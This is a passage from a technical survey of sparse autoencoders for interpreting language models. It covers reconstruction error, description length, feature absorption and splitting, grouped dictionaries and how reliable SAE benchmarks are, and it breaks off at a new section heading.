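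The 2026 suites of SAEs weren't all trained the same way. The Qwen3 SAEs from He and colleagues use JumpReLU. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used TopK with $k$ set to 50 or 100 and trained an SAE for every layer of seven models. Its dictionaries have 16 to 64 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Many latents in an SAE can end up "dead" (never active), so the team added a small term to the loss that left almost none dead.

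### The trade-off between sparsity and fidelity

Allowing more active latents generally reduces the error and makes the description longer. Researchers plot this tradeoff as a *sparsity-fidelity curve*, with L0 on one axis and variance explained or the change in loss on the other.

Delisle and Tan measured one point on this curve for many models, always using 64 active latents and four times as many directions as dimensions. At block 6 of GPT-2 small, an SAE with 3,072 directions explained 99.6% of the variance. Most of this comes from the single dominant direction that massive activations produce, as it does for their Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs (block 14, 14,336 directions). Outside that direction, the GPT-2 SAE explained about 86% of the variance, and no model they measured exceeded 88%. The SAEs still did better than PCA with 64 components, even when PCA could use a different 64 for each activation.

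The dominant direction also uses up active latents. At tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions partly aligned with it, leaving almost none to represent the rest of the activation. Handling that direction separately from the SAE reduced the loss increase in the splice test by up to 44% at the same $k$.

They also checked SAE suites from other groups, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, and Llama Scope, which covers Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many times larger the unexplained share of variance is outside the dominant direction than overall.

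| SAE suite | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, all activations | 98.8 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, without extreme activations | about 1.03 |

The differences seem to depend largely on preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it, and the ratio for the same GPT-2 dictionary is 10.9 when measured without the rescaling. The Qwen Team left activations of extreme length out of its training data, so the last row better reflects what its SAEs learned. Delisle and Tan had to guess the cutoff, but each of the three they tried removed only about 0.8% of the activations.

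Even the definition of variance explained differs between papers. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the squared error by the activations' average squared length, without first subtracting the average activation. If the average activation has a squared length of 9, the activations have a variance of 1, and the squared error is 0.2, then the variance explained is 80% under the usual definition and 98% under the paper's.

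Fidelity also depends on where in the network the SAE goes. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that splicing in reconstructions of the residual stream or of MLP outputs did little harm in the first two layers, much more in the next three, and gradually less after that. Reconstructions of attention outputs generally did more harm than either. For attention outputs, the larger of their two dictionaries also gave less stable results than the smaller at the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary breaks stable features into fragments, but they didn't test this.

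### Description length

Counting active latents ignores how much information it takes to specify each one. An alternative is to count the bits needed to write the description down.

Suppose an SAE for GPT-2 small has 16,384 latents, of which 32 are active for each token. The number of ways to choose 32 latents from 16,384 is about $2^{330}$, so naming the active ones takes

$$\log_2\binom{16384}{32} \approx 330 \text{ bits}.$$

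Recording each latent's strength with 8 bits takes another 256 bits, for a total of 586. The raw activation has 768 numbers of 16 bits each, or 12,288 bits, so the code is about 21 times shorter.

By this measure, a larger dictionary adds far fewer bits per activation than a larger L0. Quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 latents adds 64 bits, 2 for each of the 32 active latents. Doubling the number of active latents to 64 increases the total from 586 to about 1,110 bits.

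Someone reading the code also needs the dictionary. At 16 bits per number, 16,384 directions with 768 entries each take about 201 million bits. The code saves 11,702 bits per activation, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 17,200 activations, far fewer than the millions used in training. A dictionary with a separate direction for every recorded activation saves no bits overall, despite its L0 of 1, because it is as long as the list of activations it replaces.

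Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey made this argument in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) and proposed judging SAEs by the *minimum description length* principle. This older idea from statistics and information theory prefers the explanation that communicates the data in the fewest bits.

Simplifying each direction can also make a dictionary smaller. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) gave each direction only a few non-zero entries, at positions fixed before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, an SAE with seven non-zero entries out of 2,048 in each direction kept 84% of an ordinary SAE's score in the splice test, with 293 times fewer learned numbers in the decoder.

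The 586 bits describe only the reconstruction. Recovering the activation itself also requires storing the error. If the SAE explains 86% of the variance, evenly across all 768 coordinates, each coordinate of the error is about 2.7 times smaller than the original and takes 1.4 fewer bits at the same precision, a reduction of about 1,090 bits in total. The code and the error together then take about 11,790 bits, only 4% less than the raw activation. Nearly all of the compression therefore comes from leaving out the error, which is reasonable if the error is noise but not if it contains something the network uses.

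### What the error consists of

An SAE's error can be partly predicted from the activation, so it is not only noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error, and tested it on held-out activations. The map predicted about half of the error vector's variance, ranging from 15 to 72% across SAEs. The error's squared length was easier to predict linearly, with an $R^2$ of 0.7 to 0.95, often above 0.9.

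An error is linearly predictable from the activation if the dictionary lacks a direction. Suppose activations are two-dimensional and the dictionary has no direction for the second axis. The error for (3, 1) is (0, 1) and the error for (2, 5) is (0, 5), so it is always the activation's second coordinate. If the dictionary has this direction but its latent has a threshold of 2, the error is zero when the second coordinate is above 2 and equals that coordinate when it is below. No linear map can reproduce this. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of things the dictionary doesn't contain, and that the rest is mostly *introduced error*, which comes from the SAE estimating its latents wrongly.

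The short length of the reconstructions does not alone explain why the error is predictable. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if that were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1 rather than the observed value of about 0.5.

To find out how much of the error a larger dictionary could remove, Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of increasing size at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported that SAE error falls toward a floor as the dictionary grows. Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary with $m$ directions:

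$$U(m) \approx c + a\,m^{-b},$$

where $c$ is the floor. They then added the linear prediction of the error back to each reconstruction. The share that still remained unexplained, $N$, was almost the same for every dictionary size, and it was lower than the floor. This divides the error into three parts:

- *Absent features*, $U(m) - c$, are those that a larger dictionary would pick up.
- *Linear error*, $c - N$, is predictable from the activation but would remain even with a very large dictionary.
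- *Nonlinear error*, $N$, is the part that the linear map cannot predict.

Suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, the floor is 22% and $N$ is 15%. Then absent features account for 8 percentage points (30 − 22), linear error for 7 (22 − 15) and nonlinear error for 15.

Independent evidence suggests that SAEs miss some features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them.

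The floor is less certain because it is an extrapolation. It also applies only at a fixed L0, since allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error. At some other layers, nonlinear error seemed to fall slightly as the dictionary grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

Engels and colleagues allow that predictable error may come not only from missing features but also from a *dense* component, which involves many directions at once and which no sparse code could capture. To test whether their method can distinguish this component from introduced error, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, so that they knew every feature in them. They then removed some directions from the dictionary and added known amounts of noise, either to the activations (to imitate a dense component) or to the SAE's output (to imitate introduced error). Their estimates of the two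 components had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. The method failed when they built activations from random directions instead, so its breakdown of the error is reliable only if a model's real features resemble those that SAEs learn.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error behaved slightly differently. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, which left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. The latents learned from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. In the splice test, each part contributed to the increase in loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the network depends on the nonlinear part too.

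Larger SAEs also make their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. One would expect this if much of the error comes from components that don't shrink as the dictionary grows.

An SAE's encoder has to estimate all its latents in a single pass. To try to reduce the error, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, the step-by-step method that Gurnee's team used for the J-space, and kept the dictionaries fixed. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If that error does come from misjudged latents, a better search through the same dictionary doesn't fix it. SAE outputs for the preceding attention and MLP modules helped somewhat more, predicting 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

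### Do the errors matter to the network?

Two errors of the same length can affect the network very differently. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing each activation either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer, as measured by KL divergence. It still had more than twice the effect when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors accumulating across tokens did not explain the whole gap. He called the SAE errors "pathological" because they appeared to fall systematically in directions that were important for the network's predictions.

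Random points were a weak baseline because activations vary far more along some directions than others, whereas a random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, so most of it falls along directions in which activations hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two more realistic kinds of error: the difference between two real activations from other text, and the difference between two random vectors generated to have the same covariance as real activations. Both generally changed the predictions about as much as an SAE error of the same length. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with various L0 values, but at other layers the results differed considerably.

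This explains most of the gap that Gurnee found, but SAE errors still do about as much damage as adding a mixture of unrelated features to the activation.

SAE reconstructions do resemble real activations in another respect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes moving an activation in small steps toward a target and recording when the model's response changed fastest. The fastest change came at around step 41 on average, whether the target was another real activation or an SAE reconstruction of it, compared with around step 52 for a random target. It came slightly later for reconstructions than for real activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost a little information.

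*End-to-end* SAEs are trained to preserve the network's predictions directly, by minimizing KL divergence instead of squared error. They have large squared errors but do little damage in the splice test. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors without changing their direction, the predictions barely changed until the errors reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. (The average distance between two activations at that layer is 82.) The individual directions in these SAEs' dictionaries affected the output no more than those of ordinary SAEs did. Training on predictions therefore lets an SAE leave out large parts of the activation, but it doesn't seem to find directions to which the network is more sensitive.

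### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

Researchers often calculate the percentage of loss recovered relative to a baseline that replaces a layer's activations with zeros. This replacement typically harms the model's predictions so badly that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and replacing a layer's activations with zeros raises it to 11, about as bad as guessing at random among 60,000 tokens. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.24 has recovered 97%. To see how serious an increase of 0.24 is, one can ask how much less compute it would have taken to train a model with a loss of 2.24 in the first place. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in one early and influential estimate for language models, the answer is

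$$\left(\frac{2.0}{2.24}\right)^{20} \approx 0.10.$$

The model with the SAE predicts text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

The result was similar for a real model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that when Gao and colleagues put an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 with the SAE may have had different abilities from the smaller model, since two models with the same loss can be good at different things. The conversion from loss to compute also depends on the assumed relationship between them. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. But developers pay to train larger models to get those small differences, so a smaller model is a more meaningful standard of comparison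 than a model with a layer of zeros.

Loss recovered can exceed 100%, which means the reconstructions made the model better at predicting the test text. This happened for all four models in *ScopeSAE* (2026), with scores ranging from 103% for Llama-3.2-1B to 133% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. *ScopeSAE* attributes the improvement to the SAE filtering out parts of the activation that don't help with prediction. That may be right, but a faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 133% indicates a larger departure from the original model than 99% does.

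Wang and colleagues observed the same effect in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. SAEs with a small L0 reduced the loss in early layers, but the effect was much weaker or absent in the ordinary language models they used for comparison. KL divergence avoids the problem because it is positive for any change from the original predictions, including an improvement.

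### Training on one kind of text

An SAE trained on general text has to divide its dictionary among all the subjects that text covers. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical text, mainly exam questions, using about 50 million tokens and activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same capacity at every L0 they tried, and also recovered more of the loss.

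The type of error changed as well. Using the method of Engels and colleagues, they found that a linear map could predict less of the medical SAE's error from the activation than of Gemma Scope's. This fits the idea that the predictable part includes features missing from the dictionary, because a dictionary that covers only medicine has room for more medical features. The medical SAE had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the inner ear. The examples they give from a Gemma Scope dictionary include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

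The remaining error was mostly nonlinear, so specialization doesn't remove the part that larger dictionaries also fail to remove. Some of the improvement may also come from the data being easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues put all their examples into a uniform format so that the SAE would not have to learn many features for text structure. Gemma Scope's training did not have this advantage.

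The choice of training text also determines which behaviours an SAE can describe. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on general pretraining text lacked features for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. A researcher studying refusal could not have detected the missing features from the overall variance explained.

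## Does better reconstruction give more interpretable features?

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0, assuming that the more accurate dictionary is also closer to the features the network uses. This holds up to a point, since an SAE with very few active latents tends to have large errors and poor features, and allowing more active latents improves both. But an SAE can also lower its error in ways that make its dictionary harder to interpret, by merging features that occur together or by dividing one feature among dozens of latents.

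### Feature absorption

Suppose a network represents "mammal" along (1, 0) and "pig" along (0, 1), each with a strength of 1 when present. Every pig is a mammal, so "pig" never occurs without "mammal". If every input mentions a mammal and half also mention a pig, the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. The SAE has no constant terms and can use at most one latent per input.

| Dictionary | Squared error for (1, 0) | Squared error for (1, 1) | Mean |
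|---|---|---|---|
| True directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and the mixture $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true dictionary can express "mammal" or "pig" for the second activation, but not both. The mixed dictionary makes no errors, so training favors it. Its first latent is active for every mammal except pigs. Someone who looked at examples of cows, dogs and whales would label it "mammal" and then miss all the pigs. This is called *feature absorption* because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes how a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

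Allowing more latents doesn't necessarily prevent this. With an average of 1.5 latents per input, the true dictionary also reconstructs both activations perfectly, but the mixed one still needs only 1. An L1 penalty favours the mixed dictionary because the penalty for encoding (1, 1) exactly is $2\lambda$ with the true directions and $1.41\lambda$ with the mixed one. Under BatchTopK with an L0 of 1.5, the two dictionaries have the same loss, so the training objective doesn't favour the correct one.

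*Matryoshka* SAEs are meant to prevent absorption by training nested dictionaries together. A small set of latents has to reconstruct each activation without the others, so a specialized latent outside the set can't replace it for pigs. In the example, a first latent that had to reconstruct activations by itself would be active for every mammal, but its best direction would be about (0.85, 0.53), which has a large "pig" component.

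*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar compromise in synthetic data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed features, turning the children's directions toward their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE kept the parents' and children's directions separate but made siblings point partly away from each other, although the true features did not.

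Their own design, MP-SAE, changes the encoder instead. Like gradient pursuit, it selects one direction at a time to match the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. It recovered both relationships unless the siblings were very similar. On four vision models, it also explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. A better encoder can therefore improve reconstruction and feature recovery together, at least in the synthetic data, where the true features are known.

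### Can a sparsity-fidelity curve favour the wrong dictionary?

Absorption requires one feature to imply another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that weaker correlations also distort a dictionary when L0 is below the *true L0*, the average number of features present in an activation.

Their smallest experiment used five features at right angles, with two present on average. One feature, $f_0$, tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it added some of $f_0$ to each of the other four directions. When they made the correlations negative, the SAE subtracted some of $f_0$ instead.

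A latent's direction can lower the reconstruction error by compensating for a feature that has no latent of its own. Suppose "Harry Potter" is such a feature, present with strength 1 in a tenth of all activations but never together with "French poetry". The best constant estimate of its strength is 0.1. That is too high when "French poetry" is present, because the true strength is then 0, so subtracting 0.1 of "Harry Potter" from the "French poetry" direction reduces the error. Anyone who uses the resulting direction to make a model write about French poetry will also push it away from Harry Potter.

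A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. A researcher comparing the two on a sparsity-fidelity curve would discard the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it toward one that mixes features.

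Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but less than too low an L0 did. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas none were at an L0 of 5. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should overlap more. To test for this, they measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes restricted to a few latents also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs, including those for much larger models, have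 an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most are too sparse.

The toy experiments show convincingly what squared error can favour, but they assume that a true L0 exists. A real network may have many weak features and no clear cutoff for which ones to count. The right L0 may also differ between latents. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their similarity measure sometimes has a broad minimum, and they recommend it for ruling out a very low L0 rather than finding the best one. In the toy model, the correct dictionary has a higher squared error than an incorrect one only below the true L0, so the argument doesn't make every sparsity-fidelity curve misleading.

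Measurements on GPT-2 small suggest that the best L0 depends on what one wants from the latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested SAEs on ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and animals. *Family absorption* is the extent to which latents other than a family's main ones have to represent it. *Member prediction* is the accuracy of a classifier that uses at most six of the latents that detect a family to tell which member is present. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 12,288 directions:

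| L0 | Loss recovered | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.8% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| 60 | 99.3% | 48.1% | 56.0% |
| 120 | 99.6% | 52.2% | 63.0% |
| 240 | 99.8% | 61.9% | 46.1% |

Reconstruction improved at every step. Member prediction also improved up to an L0 of 120 and then fell, although the last figure covers only seven of the ten families. Absorption got worse throughout, the opposite of what the pig example would suggest, possibly because a code with more active latents can spread its representation of a family across more of them.

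### Exact reconstructions from the wrong code

An SAE can have the correct dictionary, reconstruct an activation perfectly, and still activate the wrong features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens under superposition, using a simplified SAE with the same directions for encoding and decoding, no constant terms, and no sparsity penalty.

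In one of their examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first feature has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis, so the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). Projecting it onto the three true directions and applying a ReLU gives the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation exactly, but it makes the second feature, which is the strongest, appear weaker than the first, and it omits the third.

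Let $x$ be the true strengths, $z$ the code, and $W$ the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The reconstruction error is then

$$\lVert Wx - Wz\rVert^2 = \lVert x - z\rVert^2 + (x-z)^\top (W^\top W - I)(x-z).$$

Training can measure the left side, but a reader cares about the first term on the right. In the example, $x - z$ is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so the squared error in the features is 1.28. The last term is −1.28 because the two errors cancel when the features are added. If all the directions were at right angles, $W^\top W$ would be the identity matrix and the last term would be zero.

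Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions minimize reconstruction error when overlapping features are arranged in opposite pairs, as here, or in regular polygons. More training would therefore not correct the code. An input with strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produces exactly the same activation, so the problem is not specific to SAEs. However, Cui and colleagues also prove that the SAE recovers every feature in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never occur together.

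When features are less rare, they propose giving less weight to errors in activation coordinates that several features share. This can't help in the example above, since an error of zero stays zero under any weights. But it can change what an SAE learns when its reconstruction is imperfect.

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Cui and colleagues use variance as a guide, reasoning that a coordinate with high variance is more likely to track a single feature. In synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighted SAE estimated the features better than an ordinary SAE when the features were less sparse, and it reconstructed the activations about equally well. On Pythia-160M, weighting raised the explanation score in all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points (3.8 on average).

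Variance may not be the right guide. Sarawatula and Klindt also made individual latents more informative, but they did so by giving every principal direction equal variance, which reduces the influence of those with the most variance. The two methods work on different sets of axes, and the papers measure interpretability differently, so the results don't contradict each other. But they offer little support for a general rule.

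### Feature splitting

The features discussed so far have one direction each, but other features seem to need several. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order, as do those for the days of the week. Dalili and Mahdavi found that moving an activation around one of these rings changes which month or day the model predicts.

Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. If the nearest dictionary direction is at an angle $\alpha$ to the activation, the best reconstruction leaves a fraction $\sin^2\alpha$ of the activation's squared length unexplained. To keep this to 1%, $\alpha$ must be at most 5.74 degrees, so each direction covers an arc of 11.48 degrees. Covering the whole circle therefore takes 32 directions, although two coordinates would describe every point on it exactly.

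This is *feature splitting*. One two-dimensional feature has become 32 latents, each active on its own small arc. The reconstruction is good, and each latent may be easy to label, but nothing in the code shows that the 32 latents belong together or form a circle.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Let a feature occupy $d$ dimensions, let the code use at most $k$ directions for it at once, with $k < d$, and let its activations have length $t$. To bring every reconstruction within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, the number of directions must be at least

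$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For the circle, with $d=2$ and $k=1$, the exponent is 1. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller, which reduces the allowed squared error from 1% to 0.01%, raises the number of directions from 32 to 315. For a four-dimensional feature with $k=1$, the exponent is 3, so the same gain in precision multiplies the minimum by about 1,000. (The theorem also allows negative coefficients. A direction can then cover two opposite arcs, and the circle needs only 16.) Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ directions is enough and splitting is no longer necessary.

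An L1 penalty can encourage splitting even then, because the penalty is again smaller for one diagonal direction than for two axes. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the feature is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty is not too large, adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the best achievable loss. The proof covers only L1 penalties, so it doesn't show that TopK SAEs must split features.

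They did find that TopK SAEs split features when few latents could be active at once. In synthetic data, each activation combined four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. With an L0 of 64, the SAE used about 32 latents for a 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension, presumably because a latent that can't be negative covers only one side of an axis. With an L0 of 32, it used 647 latents for the same feature, yet explained only 47% of the variance within the feature's subspace, down from 93%. Four-dimensional features still needed about eight latents. Splitting came with worse reconstruction here because even hundreds of latents couldn't make up for the small number active at once.

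### Dictionaries made of subspaces

If features have several dimensions, a dictionary could consist of small subspaces instead of single directions. Dalili and Mahdavi's *subspace-aware* SAE, or SASA, divides its latents into groups, for example of six. The encoder computes six numbers for each group, and the SAE selects the groups whose numbers form the longest vectors. It keeps all six numbers in each selected group, positive or negative, and multiplies them by the group's six directions. Sparsity therefore limits how many groups are active but not how an activation varies within a group. An added penalty discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions within groups.

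For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the best solution assigns almost every activation to one group, whose directions span exactly the feature's subspace. They have no such proof for activations that combine several features, where the encoder must also learn to choose the right groups. The penalty on unneeded dimensions works only partly. In synthetic data, it reduced the effective size of groups that represented one-dimensional features from 7.1 dimensions to 4.2, when one would be enough.

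The comparison on GPT-2 small gave every SAE 24,576 directions and an L0 of 120, which for SASA means 20 active groups of six:

| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Family absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Explanation score | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

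SASA had much less absorption than the other SAEs, and its member prediction accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK, the next best. However, its reconstructions were less faithful. SASA left three to four times as much of the loss unrecovered as the other SAEs did, although the absolute difference in loss recovered was small.

The explanation score fell too, although SASA's groups matched whole concepts better. A group that responds to days, months, years and seasons is harder to sum up in one description than a latent that responds only to "March". Splitting a feature can therefore make a dictionary look more interpretable by this measure.

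Some of SASA's advantage depends on the set-up. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had slightly less first-letter absorption than SASA (9.1% compared with 10.7%). The family test also compares a SASA group of six directions with a single latent, so the group has more room to represent a whole family.

The groups do seem to affect the network's predictions. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral-7B prompts containing a sentence that named a month, followed by the same sentence cut off just before the month. Removing the activation's component in the subspace of the group that best detected months lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Doing the same for the next-best group lowered it only to 85.9%.

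Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied the same principle to vision models. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces three *block-sparse featurizers*, which differ mainly in how they select groups and in whether the directions within a group must be at right angles. The researchers first built artificial activations by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and single directions. For the average shape, the matching group reconstructed 93 to 97% of the variance, close to the ceiling of 99%, while a TopK SAE reconstructed 53%. The SAE did worse even when it could combine as many of its best directions as a group contains (Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*).

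On DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, reconstruction improved whenever they made the groups larger, so it could not tell them what size to use. They turned to description length instead. A group saves bits because the code names it only once. In the earlier example for GPT-2 small, choosing 32 of 16,384 latents took 330 bits. If those latents formed groups of four, choosing 8 of 4,096 groups would take only

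$$\log_2\binom{4096}{8} \approx 81 \text{ bits},$$

and the code would still contain 32 numbers. On the other hand, a group that is larger than the feature it represents wastes bits on coordinates that hardly vary. For DINOv3, the total was lowest with groups of two to four directions. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16, the average group still effectively used only about three. They suggest that this reflects the three-dimensional world that the images show, so the number may not apply to language models.

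Cammarata studied the image classifier InceptionV1, which has well-known neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. SAEs had found further latents for the angles in between. A single group of 16 directions responded to curves at every angle and represented them as one closed loop.

As the curve in the image turns through 360 degrees, the activation follows a loop that goes once around a circle in one plane, twice around in a second and three times around in a third. These planes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the group's variance, so a two-dimensional group would have missed about 40% of it. The second plane explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

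Anyone interpreting a grouped dictionary still has to describe what varies inside each group. The coordinates within a group can often be rotated freely without changing its reconstructions, so individual coordinates may not mean anything. Fel and colleagues apply PCA to each group's output and colour image patches by the result. This shows, for example, that different positions within one group correspond to different parts of an arch. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they often had to inspect groups by hand.

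### What the benchmarks show

To find out whether better reconstruction makes SAEs more useful in practice, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 of them on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs, three dictionary sizes and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. SAEBench scores them on eight measures. One is loss recovered, and another is the explanation score. The others test what the latents can do:

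- *Sparse probing* tests whether one or a few latents can detect a labelled concept.
- The absorption score uses the first letters of words.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and spare related ones, such as making the model treat Paris as a Japanese city whose people still speak French.
- *Unlearning* tests whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.
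- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether deleting a few latents removes the unwanted one.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms the detection of that class alone.

SAEs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs, yet at typical L0 values they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their advantage grew with dictionary size. The online announcement of *SAEBench* gives no overall score, because the best SAE depends on the task.

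Matryoshka SAEs don't always reduce absorption, however. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiments, the Matryoshka SAEs had the most first-letter absorption of the four designs, 37.5% compared with 21.7% for TopK. Both papers use versions of the same test, but on different models and with different training, and neither explains why the results differ.

Two of the five measures that favour Matryoshka SAEs, SCR and TPP, are also unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests and concluded that researchers should stop using these two to compare SAEs. When each test deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, SAEs that had recovered the features less well got higher SCR scores when many latents were deleted. That leaves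 RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption as evidence for the Matryoshka design, and Chanin did not audit the absorption score.

He also ran each test five times on the same SAE to see how much the scores varied by chance. A difference between two explanation scores is reliable only if it is at least 1.6 percentage points. By that standard, SASA's lower score and the average gain from Cui and colleagues' weighting are probably real, but the smallest gains in individual layers could be noise.

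Even when explanation scores are reliable, a latent can score well and help reconstruct activations without reflecting anything the network learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The explanation scores and other common measures of SAE quality were broadly similar to those for trained transformers. Even a random transformer gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words, and these are easy to describe.

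Benchmarks are also much better at separating very different SAEs than similar ones. When Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with two L0 values, the rankings from different measures were moderately correlated, at 0.44 on average. He then compared four versions of the Matryoshka design, training each from three random starting points. The average correlation was only 0.08, and on several measures a different version scored best for each starting point. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A small design change can therefore clearly improve reconstruction while its effect on interpretability is too small or too noisy to detect.

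## How much of an activation can be rebuilt from words or known features?

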